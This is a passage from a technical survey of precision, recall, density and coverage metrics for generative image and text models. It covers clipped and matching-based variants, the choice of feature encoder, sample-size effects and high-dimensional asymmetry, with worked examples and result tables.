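Capping the radii also lowers the score of good samples. Salvy and colleagues therefore compute D for the real data, leaving out each sample's own ball, and divide the model's D by the result. The final score is this ratio, capped at 1. The table shows each step for five models, the first four trained on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet.

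| Model | Density | Radii capped | Contributions capped too (D) | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFGM++ | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| ACGAN-Mod | 2.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RESFLOW | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DiT-XL-2, guided | 1.65 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Capping the radii accounts for most of the drop in score for ACGAN-Mod and RESFLOW, whose high Density came almost entirely from outliers' balls. Real ImageNet photographs have a D of about 0.39, so the guided DiT-XL-2 has a ratio of about 1.6 before the final step caps it at 1.00. The reported score therefore does not show that this model's images are more typical than real ones.

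Clipped Coverage caps only the contributions:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\big]\right).$$

A ball around a real sample now counts in full only if it contains at least k generated samples, instead of one. The radii don't change, so that every ball holds the same share of the real data.

C also needs correcting, because a perfect model doesn't reach 1. The number of generated samples in a ball varies by chance, and balls with too few lower the score, while the cap stops the others from raising it. For k = 5 and large, equal sample sizes, a perfect model averages about 0.75. If half of its samples are noise, the average is about 0.47, so dividing by 0.75 would overstate the share of good samples. Salvy and colleagues instead derive the expected C for every possible number of good samples and report the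 share whose expected C matches the model's, so a C of 0.75 becomes 1 and a C of 0.47 becomes 0.5.

A score of 0.4 means that the model does as well as a mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise. The best CIFAR-10 and face generators scored about 0.4 on the two measures, and the best ImageNet generators reached 1. Salvy and colleagues remark that the scores seemed to rise with the size of the training set. The comparison with noise helps set a scale, but it does not describe the output, because a model whose pictures are all slightly wrong can also score 0.4.

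The correction assumes the real sample is large and mostly clean. In the five-point example with k = 2, D is 0.6, and the real points also score 0.6 against themselves, so Clipped Density is 1.0. Clipped Coverage is also 1.0.

The new rule also changes what the score estimates. As k grows, the number of generated samples in the ball around x, divided by k, approaches Q(x)/P(x) if N = M. C therefore approaches

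$$\sum_x P(x)\,\min\left(1, \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right) = \sum_x \min\big(P(x), Q(x)\big),$$

which is one minus the total variation distance. This is the point on the curve of Sajjadi and colleagues where precision equals recall, and no longer the support recall at its end. Clipped Coverage can therefore register wrong proportions, but it also falls when the model adds rubbish. The model that covers all ten numerals and draws scribbles a quarter of the time has a support recall of 1 and a Clipped Coverage of about 0.75. Its Clipped Density is about 0.75 too, so the same fault lowers both scores. A model that only leaves out numerals loses Clipped Coverage alone.

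### Matching samples one to one

Coverage lets one generated sample cover many real ones. *CADMA* (capacity-aware coverage decomposition, 2026) instead pairs real samples with generated ones, and each sample can belong to only one pair. A real and a generated sample can be paired if the generated one lies inside the real one's ball, whose radius is again r_k but capped at the mean radius. The standard Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs.

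Let N_mat be that number, N_cov the number of real balls that contain a generated sample, and M_cov the number of generated samples that lie in some real ball. With equal sample sizes, the three scores are

$$C_{\text{cap}} = \frac{N_{\text{mat}}}{N}, \qquad D_{\text{drop}} = \frac{N_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{mat}}}{N}, \qquad D_{\text{collapse}} = \frac{M_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{mat}}}{N}.$$

C_cap is the share of real samples with a partner. D_drop counts real samples that have generated samples nearby but no partner, because there are too few generated samples to match them all. D_collapse counts the surplus generated samples where they outnumber real ones. C_cap and D_drop add up to Coverage computed with the capped radii, and C_cap and D_collapse add up to the ball version of precision.

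In the earlier example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and Q = (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.2) for 1s, 2s, 3s and scribbles. Suppose we draw 1,000 samples from each, and any real image can pair with any generated image of the same kind. The 500 real and 700 generated 1s make 500 pairs, leaving 200 generated 1s unpaired. The 300 real and 100 generated 2s make 100 pairs, leaving 200 real 2s unpaired. The 200 real 3s and 200 generated scribbles have no possible partners. So C_cap is 0.6, and D_drop and D_collapse are both 0.2.

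The matched share of 0.6 is again the sum of min(P, Q), so C_cap has the same target as Clipped Coverage. Although *CADMA* defines recall as P(supp Q), its main tests use the shared probability as the correct value. In one test, it gradually moves generated samples from six modes of a Gaussian mixture into the seventh and treats a linear fall from 1 to 1/7 as correct. Support recall would stay at 1 until the last samples had left the six modes.

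Although D_drop is labelled "mode dropping", it covers only regions where the model produces some samples but too few. The missing 3s lower C_cap but add nothing to D_drop, and in the test with seven modes, D_drop rose at first and then fell as the six modes became empty. Finding modes that are missing altogether requires looking at the real samples that no generated sample covers.

On the five-point example with k = 2, the Coverage of 1.0 splits into a C_cap of 0.6 and a D_drop of 0.4. Four real points lie close to only two generated ones, so two of the four remain unmatched. D_collapse is 0.2 because only one of the points 9 and 12 can be matched to the outlier.

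On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the split distinguishes two models with similar precision, Efficient-VDVAE (a VAE, 0.448) and LDM (a diffusion model, 0.430). LDM has a C_cap of 0.606 and a D_collapse of 0.067, while Efficient-VDVAE has 0.417 and 0.223. This indicates that the VAE's plausible faces are concentrated in a smaller part of the data.

The pairing also shows which images are responsible. Among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from StyleGAN-XL, the researchers found too many red cars, too few bat-like aircraft and ostrich-like birds, and no match for some old-style aircraft and roosters.

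The method needs larger neighbourhoods than the others (k = 70 by default), because in small ones many samples have no free partner and even a perfect model scores low. On CIFAR-10 the results were stable for k between 40 and 80, though the researchers used k = 20 for the large generator comparisons. Matching adds little computation. With 50,000 samples in each set, the whole calculation took 193 seconds, compared with 180 for Coverage, and matching and scoring accounted for 1.6 of the 193. The method assumes equal sample sizes, and the researchers have tested it mainly on images.

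### Entropies and cross-entropies

Fox and colleagues argue that scores built on a ratio of densities are unsuited to precision, because the ratio falls wherever the model produces many samples, even if they are all realistic. They use separate averages of log-densities instead:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{1}{p(x)}\right] - H(P),$$

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{1}{q(x)}\right] - H(P), \qquad \mathrm{RE} = H(Q) - H(P).$$

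The entropy H is the average of log(1/density) under the distribution itself, and is higher for more spread-out distributions. Precision cross-entropy (PCE) is high when the model's samples are unlikely under the reference distribution. Recall cross-entropy (RCE) is high when reference data are unlikely under the model. Recall entropy (RE) compares the spread of the two distributions and is negative when the model's samples are too alike. All three metrics are 0 for a perfect model.

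A ten-dimensional example shows why they keep the terms separate. The reference is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the model is a Gaussian with the same centre but a different variance. Most of these values follow from figures that Fox and colleagues report, and the RCE column follows from the standard formula for Gaussians.

| Model's variance | PCE | RCE | RE | PCE − RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
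| 0.25 | −3.75 | 8.07 | −6.93 | 3.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 7.50 | 1.58 | 4.58 | 2.92 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is almost the same for the model that varies too little and the one that varies too much. PCE differs between the two because the first model's samples are all highly plausible, while the second's often are not.

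To estimate these quantities, Fox and colleagues use the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour to approximate density. Apart from a small correction, PCE in d dimensions is d times the difference between two averages. One is the average log-distance from a generated sample to its k-th nearest real sample, and the other is the same average taken from real samples. A lone outlier has little influence because, with k = 2, the distance from a generated point next to it is measured to a second real point, and the logarithm dampens long distances. However, the scores have no fixed range and grow with the number of dimensions, so a PCE of 7 is hard to interpret without scores for other models in the same feature space.

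Reporting RCE and RE separately distinguishes missing kinds of data from a lack of variety within each kind. When Fox and colleagues removed 100 ImageNet classes at a time from a generated set, RCE and Coverage changed a lot and RE hardly changed. When they instead used a sampling setting that makes each class's images more alike, RE was the only diversity score that changed much. Each score is a sum over samples, so one can trace it to individual images. A generated image with a strongly negative contribution to PCE is unusually close to real ones, which may mean that the model has copied its training data.

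## The feature space in which samples are compared

Every estimator described so far can run on feature vectors, and most use the distances between them. The network that produces the vectors, called an encoder, therefore determines which samples count as close. Changing the encoder changes precision and recall, even if the samples, the formula and k stay the same.

### What an embedding should keep

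Pixel distances can be large between photographs that look almost the same, as Theis and colleagues showed with shifted image windows. They can also be small when a viewer sees the difference at once, as between a photograph and a slightly blurred copy. Comparing strings directly has both problems. "The film was dull" is one letter away from "The film was full" but shares no words with "I found that movie boring", which means nearly the same thing.

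Raw pixels work for finding copies of training images. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models and found the nearest training image to each. They compared that distance with the usual distances around the training image. Most models trained on CIFAR-10 had reproduced some training images almost pixel for pixel, but the paper found no conclusive sign of this on three larger datasets.

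For precision and recall, the embedding should place two samples close together if a person would call them alike. It should ignore small shifts and similar changes but keep enough detail to reveal a deformed hand or a missing kind of dog. These aims conflict. For example, training a network to label every dog "dog" encourages it to discard the differences between dogs, but recall within that class depends on those differences.

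An encoder that discards a difference between samples can raise the scores, as the four-outcome example from earlier shows. The reference is P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and the model is Q = (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.2) for 1s, 2s, 3s and scribbles. Support precision and support recall are both 0.8, and the shared mass is 0.6. If the encoder maps 3s and scribbles to the same point, scribbles become indistinguishable from 3s, so both support scores rise to 1 and the shared mass rises to 0.8. If it instead merges 1s with 2s, the support scores stay at 0.8, but the model's wrong proportions of 1s and 2s are hidden, so the shared mass also rises to 0.8.

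An encoder can never lower the true precision-recall curve, because any rule that distinguishes real from generated items by their features can also be applied to the items themselves by first computing their features. True precision and recall therefore depend on the encoder, and are at least as high as those of the raw data. A higher score in one feature space than in another does not mean that the estimate is better.

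### Encoders for images

| Encoder | Training | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | labels for 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2,048 numbers from the last pooling layer |
| VGG-16 | labels for 1,000 ImageNet classes | 4,096 numbers from the second fully connected layer |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 142 million images without labels | 1,024 numbers |

Inception-v3 became the default through FID, and most papers that report precision and recall on ImageNet still use it. DINOv2 learns without labels. Two networks receive different views of the same image, and training makes one network's output predictable from the other's.

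Kynkäänniemi and colleagues preferred the second fully connected layer of VGG-16 to its convolutional layers. Other researchers had shown that nearest neighbours in the fully connected layer are images with similar content. A separate group had built a distance from the convolutional layers that agreed well with people's judgements of corrupted images, but it was designed to compare an image with a damaged version of itself. Precision compares a generated image with different images, whose layouts rarely match.

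### Networks with random weights

Both of those networks learned from photographs, so their features may not suit other kinds of data. Naeem and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing the trained VGG-16 with untrained copies that had random weights, one with the same 4,096 features and another with only 64. On StyleGAN faces, scores from the 64 random features followed the same trend as scores from the trained network as truncation varied.

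Naeem and colleagues then tested data other than photographs. A GAN trained on MNIST drew digits that looked good, but its Density was 0.047 with the trained features, compared with 0.491 with the 64 random ones. Another GAN generated recordings of spoken digits from "zero" to "nine", which the researchers compared as spectrograms, pictures of sound frequencies over time. When they replaced the trained features with the random ones, its recall rose from 0.029 to 0.572 and its Coverage from 0.020 to 0.653. The recordings sounded poor but included many different digits, so the researchers considered the higher values more sensible.

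A random network can work because its layers apply the same small filters across the whole image and combine neighbouring responses, which gives some tolerance to small shifts. But nobody knows the correct recall for the spoken digits, so the argument that 0.572 is right depends on the researchers' impression of the samples. The two encoders differ in their number of features as well as in training, and the number of features affects these estimators by itself, as the next section explains. The experiment is convincing evidence that scores from a network trained on photographs can be misleading for other data, but weaker evidence that random features give correct scores.

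### Encoders against human judgement

Stein and colleagues tested encoders on a larger scale by asking people which images looked real. The 41 models they used covered four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, LSUN-Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms) and FFHQ (faces). For each model, at least 25 people looked at 200 images one at a time, half real and half generated, and labelled each as real or fake. They practised on 40 images first, and learned the correct answer after every choice. Each model's score was the human error rate, the share of images labelled wrongly. An error rate of 0.5 means people did no better than guessing. In total, 1,036 participants gave more than 207,000 answers.

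FID often disagreed with human judgments of the images. On LSUN-Bedroom, the diffusion model ADM-dropout and the GAN Projected-GAN had nearly equal FIDs of 2.20 and 2.23, but people's error rates in telling generated images from real ones were 0.39 and 0.14. With DINOv2, one of eight other encoders tested, the Fréchet distance was 60 for the diffusion model and 636 for the GAN, which matches the human judgments.

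With Inception features, no common metric correlated strongly with the error rate except on CIFAR-10. DINOv2 did much better, and so did two other networks trained without class labels: CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. A newer classifier trained on more images and more classes had weaknesses similar to Inception's. Heat maps of the regions that most affected the Fréchet distance suggest why Inception did worse than DINOv2. Inception's features often depended on things other than the face in portraits and on a single object in bedrooms, while DINOv2's features reflected the main objects and the overall structure.

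People judged single images, while FID also responds to variety, so a model whose images are too alike could deserve a worse FID than its realism suggests. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class and found that it did not explain the disagreement between FID and human judgments. They also found that people generally did not mistake unusual real images for fakes. The correlations still rest on only 8 to 13 models per dataset. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

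Changing the encoder helped the Fréchet distance more than it helped precision. The following scores use DINOv2 features, 10,000 samples and k = 5.

| CIFAR-10 | Human error rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESFLOW | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| PFGM++ | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Real test images | – | 0.88 | 0.88 |

People recognized RESFLOW's images as fake more easily than those of any other CIFAR-10 model, yet its precision was the highest and almost equal to that of real images. Its Density was also far too high, at 1.91 compared with 1.01 for the real test images. The huge balls around a few outliers, described earlier, inflate this model's scores, and using DINOv2 features does not remove them. Stein and colleagues concluded that precision measures more than fidelity and that the Fréchet distance with a good encoder is preferable. They also argued that recall measures more than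 diversity, because it correlated with the human error rate and a pure measure of diversity should not. The argument about recall is less convincing, because better models often produce images that are both more realistic and more varied.

An encoder can also suit one task and fail at another. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For 50,000 real ImageNet pictures, it was 89 with Inception and 763 with DINOv2. For pictures from DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model, at a setting that visibly reduces the variety within each class, the score rose to 130 with Inception but fell to 672 with DINOv2. With MAE it was about 1.2 for both sets, which means nearly all the feature vectors point in almost the same direction. Yet Fréchet distances computed with MAE agreed well with human judgments.

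### What followed from the study

Newer evaluation work has largely moved to DINOv2. Salvy and colleagues compute all their image scores with the ViT-L/14 version, as Stein and colleagues recommend. Vashist and colleagues use the larger ViT-g/14 and, for precision and recall, scale every feature vector to length 1. Scaling each vector separately can change which points lie in which balls, unlike multiplying all the features by the same number, which changes radii and distances by the same factor and leaves the ball scores unchanged. Two papers that both report "DINOv2 precision" may therefore be using different feature spaces.

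Larger versions of the network take longer to run, so the choice of size is a compromise. On the graphics card that Stein and colleagues used, embedding 50,000 images took about 4 minutes with the ViT-B/14 version, 15 minutes with ViT-L/14 and 85 minutes with ViT-G/14. They recommended ViT-L/14 for final results and ViT-B/14 for tracking a model during development.

Another problem with Inception features is that developers now train generators directly against them. In the comparison by Vashist and colleagues, tuning the generator JiT-H to reduce the Fréchet distance on Inception features lowered its FID from 1.65 to 0.39. With DINOv2 features, the tuned version was worse on every score. Its Fréchet distance rose from 80 to 124, its precision fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and its recall fell from 0.40 to 0.33. Some loss of quality is unsurprising, because the tuned version makes an image in one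 step while the original ran its network 99 times, but FID improved greatly.

DINOv2 may not stay independent of the generators it is used to evaluate either. REPA, a popular training method, pulls a generator's internal features towards those of a pretrained encoder, commonly DINOv2. Adding REPA to the generator SiT-XL/2 roughly halved the DINOv2 Fréchet distance, from 151 to 76. FID also improved, from 1.74 to 1.03, so the gain was not confined to DINOv2. For models trained this way, though, a score from a different encoder is more convincing.

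Vashist and colleagues argue that a better encoder does not fix the weaknesses of the Fréchet distance and the ball method. Stein and colleagues warn that their results cover only everyday colour images meant for human viewers. Whether DINOv2 suits medical or astronomical images was an open question.

### Encoders for text

Two kinds of encoder are common for text. Some, such as E5, are trained to place texts with related meanings close together. Others are language models such as GPT-2, whose internal activations serve as the feature vector even though the model was trained only to predict the next word.

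Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compared the two while testing a new pair of scores for judging training data. They embed both sets of texts and summarize each as a list of topics with weights, usually by fitting a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose the texts under evaluation have topics g with weights a, and the reference has topics h with weights b. Their scores are

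$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-C/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-C)/\kappa}, \qquad C = \sum_i a_i \min_j d(g_i, h_j).$$

C is the average distance from an evaluated topic to the nearest reference topic. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the evaluated weights must be moved to reproduce the reference weights. The scale κ is the average distance between two random reference topics. Diversity measures the extra distance needed to cover every reference topic in the right proportion, and the product of the two scores depends only on W.

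For example, let the reference have two equally common topics at positions 0 and 1 on a line, so that κ = 0.5.

| Evaluated texts | C | W | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the topic at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| both topics, in proportions 9 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| both topics equally, each shifted by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1 |

In the second row, support recall would be 1, but diversity registers the wrong proportions.

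Wang and colleagues tested the scores on ten collections of scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, each with ten labelled topics. As they added topics to the evaluated texts, diversity rose in all ten collections, while fidelity showed no consistent trend. When they instead replaced reference topics with unrelated ones, fidelity fell by only about 0.01 per topic.

They then repeated part of the test on the five Wikipedia collections, using a small version of E5 and GPT-2, and also computed precision and recall with nearest-neighbour balls. Both pairs of scores gave similar results with both encoders. This is reassuring for comparisons of broad topics, which almost any language network can separate, but it is weak evidence that the encoders would agree on finer differences, such as whether an argument makes sense.

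A second experiment used synthetic school mathematics problems, where the differences are subtler. To make each of seven sets, a language model repeatedly rewrote between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard collection, until the set was about as large as the original. The E5 vectors of these problems formed no clear clusters, and three clustering methods failed on them, so the researchers compared individual vectors instead of topics. The k-means method of Sajjadi and colleagues would probably have given arbitrary bins on these vectors.

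The diversity scores still rose with the number of original problems behind each set, and they had a correlation of 0.97 with the test accuracy of a small language model trained on each set. But there were only seven sets, all built to differ in variety, so diversity scores and accuracy were likely to rise together. The result shows that E5 registers this kind of variety, but not that the score predicts accuracy in general.

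### One model in two feature spaces

Vashist and colleagues evaluated iMF-XL/2, a one-step ImageNet generator, with both Inception and DINOv2. Both rows use k = 1.

| Features | Generated images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-g/14, length 1) | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With Inception features, recall is lower than precision, which suggests that the model's main fault is missing variety. With DINOv2 features, precision is lower than recall, and the main fault seems to be implausible images. The different sample sizes make the comparison imperfect, but they alone do not explain the drop in precision, because precision is an average over the generated images and its expected value does not depend on how many there are.

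These scores also need a baseline. In the same Inception setting, real ImageNet photographs had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.52, so the model's score of 0.52 is as good as that of real data. A precision of 0.20 with DINOv2 is also hard to interpret without the score of real images in that space.

A precision or recall score therefore means little unless the paper also states the encoder, its exact version and weights, the layer, any scaling of the vectors, and how the images were prepared. Stein and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for a face generator whose published value was 4.30, and traced the whole difference to the filter used to shrink the real photographs. Readers also need to know k, the numbers of real and generated samples, and whether the real ones came from the training set. The most useful addition is the score of held-out real data under identical settings, as in the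 CIFAR-10 table above, so that readers can compare the model with it.

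## How the number of samples changes the scores

If a model has learned its reference distribution perfectly, its true precision and recall are both 1. An estimator can therefore be tested on two sets of samples from the same distribution, since any shortfall from 1 is the estimator's error. Naeem and colleagues ran this test on standard Gaussians in 64 dimensions. The nearest-neighbour balls gave a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, so about a third of a perfect model's samples were classed as implausible. Density was 1.06 and Coverage was 0.97.

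### Why a perfect model falls short of 1

When P and Q are the same, expected precision is the probability that a new draw from P lands in at least one of the N balls around the real samples. The draw lies in k balls on average, whatever the data, so expected Density is exactly 1. Expected precision, however, depends on how unevenly the balls cover the points. In 64 dimensions, points near the centre lie in very many balls, while many points further out lie in none.

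This unevenness varies between datasets, and Naeem and colleagues found no simple formula for it. At the same N and k, precision and recall for the Gaussians differed clearly from those for VGG-16 features of real faces.

For data on a line and k = 1, one can calculate the shortfall exactly. A new point lands in a gap between two neighbouring real points. Each of those two points has a ball whose radius is the shorter of the gaps on its two sides. The new point can fall outside both balls only if its gap is longer than the two adjoining gaps combined and it lands in the uncovered middle. In a large sample, the gaps vary like waiting times between random arrivals, and the chance of falling outside both balls is 1/4. Precision is therefore about 0.75 with either a thousand samples or a billion, because extra samples shrink the gaps and the balls by the same factor.

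Swapping the two sets turns precision into recall. For a perfect model, expected precision depends on N and k but not on M, so expected recall is the same function of M and k.

### The formula for Coverage

Coverage is easier to analyse because it depends only on the order of distances. For a real sample x, we can rank the other N − 1 real samples and the M generated samples together by their distance from x. The ball around x extends to the k-th nearest of these real samples, so x is uncovered exactly when the k nearest samples overall are all real.

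If P and Q are the same, every arrangement of the colours is equally likely. The first point is blue with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1), the next is then blue with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on. The same holds for every real sample, which gives the formula of Naeem and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}.$$

Suppose both sets come from the same distribution, with five samples in each and k = 2. The chance that a real sample's two nearest neighbours in the combined set are both real is 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6, so expected Coverage is 0.83. For large sets of N real and M generated samples, expected Coverage is approximately 1 − (N/(N + M))^k, so it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the set sizes. It does not depend on the type of data or the number of dimensions. Tests on Gaussian data and on faces both agreed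 with the formula.

This table gives the expected Coverage of a perfect model at k = 5.

| Real samples (N) | Generated samples (M) | Expected Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.97 |

A flawless model gets a Coverage of 0.38 when 1,000 generated samples are compared with 10,000 real ones, although a reader would probably take that score to mean that the model misses most of the data.

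Using more generated samples than real ones can inflate Coverage. If half of a model's samples are perfect and half are noise, its Coverage is about 0.87 with equal numbers of real and generated samples. It rises to 0.998 with 50,000 generated samples and 10,000 real ones, because the 25,000 good samples are enough to put at least one in the ball around nearly every real sample.

Naeem and colleagues used the formula to choose settings that would give a perfect model a score above 0.95. They set N = M = 10,000 to keep the computation manageable and chose k = 5, because k = 4 would have given 0.94. They said nobody knew the exact principle behind the ball method's defaults of k = 3 and 50,000 samples. Their own rule doesn't guarantee that a poor model scores badly.

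Salvy and colleagues derived a similar formula for Clipped Coverage, which counts the generated samples in each ball up to a limit of k. If P and Q are the same, the share of the distribution inside a real ball follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k. The number of generated samples in the ball then follows a binomial distribution with that share. Averaging the capped count and dividing it by k gives

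$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_j\,\min(j,k), \qquad \pi_j = \frac{M!}{j!\,(M-j)!}\cdot\frac{B(N-k+M-j,\;k+j)}{B(N-k,\;k)},$$

where π_j is the probability that the ball contains exactly j generated samples and B is the beta function. With 10,000 real samples, 1,000 generated ones and k = 5, a ball holds half a generated sample on average, and a perfect model's raw score is only 0.10. The calibration step converts this to 1, so Clipped Coverage has the same ideal value at every N, M and k.

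### Real photographs in place of a model's output

Vashist and colleagues studied the same question on images, using Inception features and k = 1. They used 10,000 real ImageNet images as the reference set and random subsets of the real ImageNet training images as the "generated" set. The last two columns are the symmetric scores from 2023, each the lower of two ball-based scores.

| "Generated" images | Precision | Recall | Symmetric precision | Symmetric recall |
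|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Precision stays the same because it doesn't depend on M. Recall barely changes because five times as many generated images produce five times as many balls, but the balls are smaller, and the two effects cancel almost exactly, as they do on a line. Both scores stay near 0.5, half of their true value.

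Vashist and colleagues regard the flat recall as a fault. They think a diversity score should improve as the generated set becomes denser, because each real image then has a closer generated neighbour. That is reasonable for a score that describes a particular set of images, but a score that describes the model shouldn't depend on how many images the evaluator generated. The more serious problem in this test is that recall stays near 0.5 when it should be 1.

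The symmetric precision fell by two-thirds even though every image was a real photograph. It is the lower of ordinary precision and the share of generated images whose own ball contains a real image. The colouring argument applies to this share with the two sets swapped, and at k = 1 it gives N/(M + N − 1), which is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17 for the three sizes. These match the measured values exactly, so the whole fall comes from the unequal sets. Coverage would have risen from 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.83, so at least one ball-based diversity score rises when the generated set is denser.

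Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with distances between the two sets. They measure fidelity by the distances from generated images to their nearest real ones, and coverage by the distances from real images to their nearest generated ones. In the same test, the fidelity distance stayed at about 10.6, while the coverage distance fell from 10.57 to 9.90 and then 9.56. They wanted the coverage distance to respond this way, but it means that coverage distances from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

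### Why precision fell with larger sets of street scenes

In the street-scene study *PrITTI*, precision fell consistently as the numbers of real and generated scenes grew, while recall stayed fairly stable. The researchers always generated as many scenes as they had real ones, and tried k = 3 and k = 5. They chose the real scenes in two ways, and precision fell with both. One was to set a minimum distance between the places where the car had recorded its surroundings, which left 3,855 scenes at 10 metres and 32,203 at 1 metre. The other was to pick 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 scenes that lay as far apart as possible.

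They explain that the balls around real scenes shrink as the scenes become more densely packed, so even realistic generated scenes are less likely to fall inside one. This does not happen to a perfect model, because its samples get closer to the real ones at the same rate as the balls shrink. An imperfect model's samples stay some distance from the data however many real samples there are, so they fall outside the balls once the balls are smaller than that distance.

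*PrITTI* also reports distances that support this account. With VGG-16 features and 50,000 scenes in each set, a real scene was on average 22.5 from its nearest real neighbour, and a generated scene was on average 52.2 from its nearest real scene. The largest distance from a real scene to its nearest real neighbour was 58.7, so most generated scenes would have been outside every ball at k = 1.

The lower precision at large N may then be more accurate. The true support of the real scenes probably excludes many generated scenes that the large balls at small N cover. The main results in *PrITTI* use 1,000 widely spaced real scenes, the sample size at which precision was highest, and give the smallest version of the model a precision of 0.71. *PrITTI* evaluates all the competing methods against the same 1,000 scenes, so the comparison is fair, but the 0.71 means little by itself.

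The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of scenes from that of their spacing, because adding scenes also brought them closer together. Two recordings made a metre apart show nearly the same street, so their balls are tiny. Neither way of choosing scenes gives a random sample of P, which the formulas for perfect models assume.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sample size affects their scores only weakly. This is compatible with both studies because the balls shrink more slowly in higher dimensions. In data with d effective dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour is roughly proportional to (k/N)^(1/d). Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples therefore shrinks the balls to 32% of their radius in 2 dimensions, 79% in 10, and 96% in 64. In features with many effective dimensions, the balls hardly shrink as N grows, so the scores hardly change, and a stable score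 is not evidence that the estimate is close to the true value.

### What goes wrong in many dimensions

In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) studied an unexpected consequence of the balls shrinking slowly. They simulated a reference distribution and a learned distribution, each uniform over the surface of its own sphere, with both spheres sharing a centre. They varied the radius of the learned distribution's sphere and drew 10,000 samples from each distribution, with k = 5. The two surfaces have no point in common unless the radii are equal, so precision and recall should be high only when the radii are nearly the same.

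This happened in few dimensions, but in many dimensions a generated sphere inside the real one got high precision and low recall, and one outside it got low precision and high recall. A sphere far inside the real one could get much higher precision than a sphere barely outside it. The simulation gave the same pattern with cubes and Gaussians, whose samples in many dimensions lie close to a sphere.

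Two random points on a sphere in many dimensions almost always lie at nearly a right angle as seen from the centre. If the real sphere has radius 1, two real points are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so even a ball that extends only to a point's nearest neighbours has a radius close to 1.41. If the generated sphere has radius r, its balls have a radius of about 1.41r, and a real point and a generated point are about √(1 + r²) apart.

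| Radius of generated sphere | Real-to-generated distance | Radius of real balls | Radius of generated balls | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 0 | 1 |

The true scores in both rows are 0. The estimates of 1 and 0 are limits as the dimension grows. With 10,000 samples, a point's nearest neighbours are somewhat closer than 1.41, but this difference shrinks as dimensions are added unless the number of samples grows exponentially with them. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed derive the limits assuming it does not. With unlimited samples, the balls would close in on the sphere and the asymmetry would disappear, but no practical number of samples is large enough for this.

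They then looked for the same effect in real images, using VGG-16 features of CelebA face photographs and CIFAR-10 images. The test images were the reference set. The "generated" set was training images with altered contrast, so that they knew which way the images had moved relative to the data. Images at 40% contrast always got higher precision than images at normal or higher contrast. Images at double contrast were badly overexposed but always got higher recall than those at 40%, although both sets showed the same variety of subjects. Someone comparing two models by precision could therefore prefer the one that produces lower-contrast images.

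### The symmetric scores

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed noticed that the direction of the error depends on which set has the balls. Ordinary precision draws them around real samples. Its complement draws them around generated samples and counts those whose ball contains a real one. In the sphere example, a generated ball of radius 1.41r contains a real point only if r is greater than 1, so the complement is 0 inside and 1 outside, the reverse of precision. They define

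$$\text{symmetric precision} = \min(\text{precision},\ \text{complement of precision}),$$

$$\text{symmetric recall} = \min(\text{recall},\ \text{Coverage}).$$

Coverage serves as the complement for recall. In the sphere simulations, both symmetric scores peaked when the radii were equal and fell on either side. On the photographs, both scores stayed below 0.5 for the washed-out and overexposed sets. Some asymmetry remained, perhaps because VGG-16 responds differently to raised and lowered contrast.

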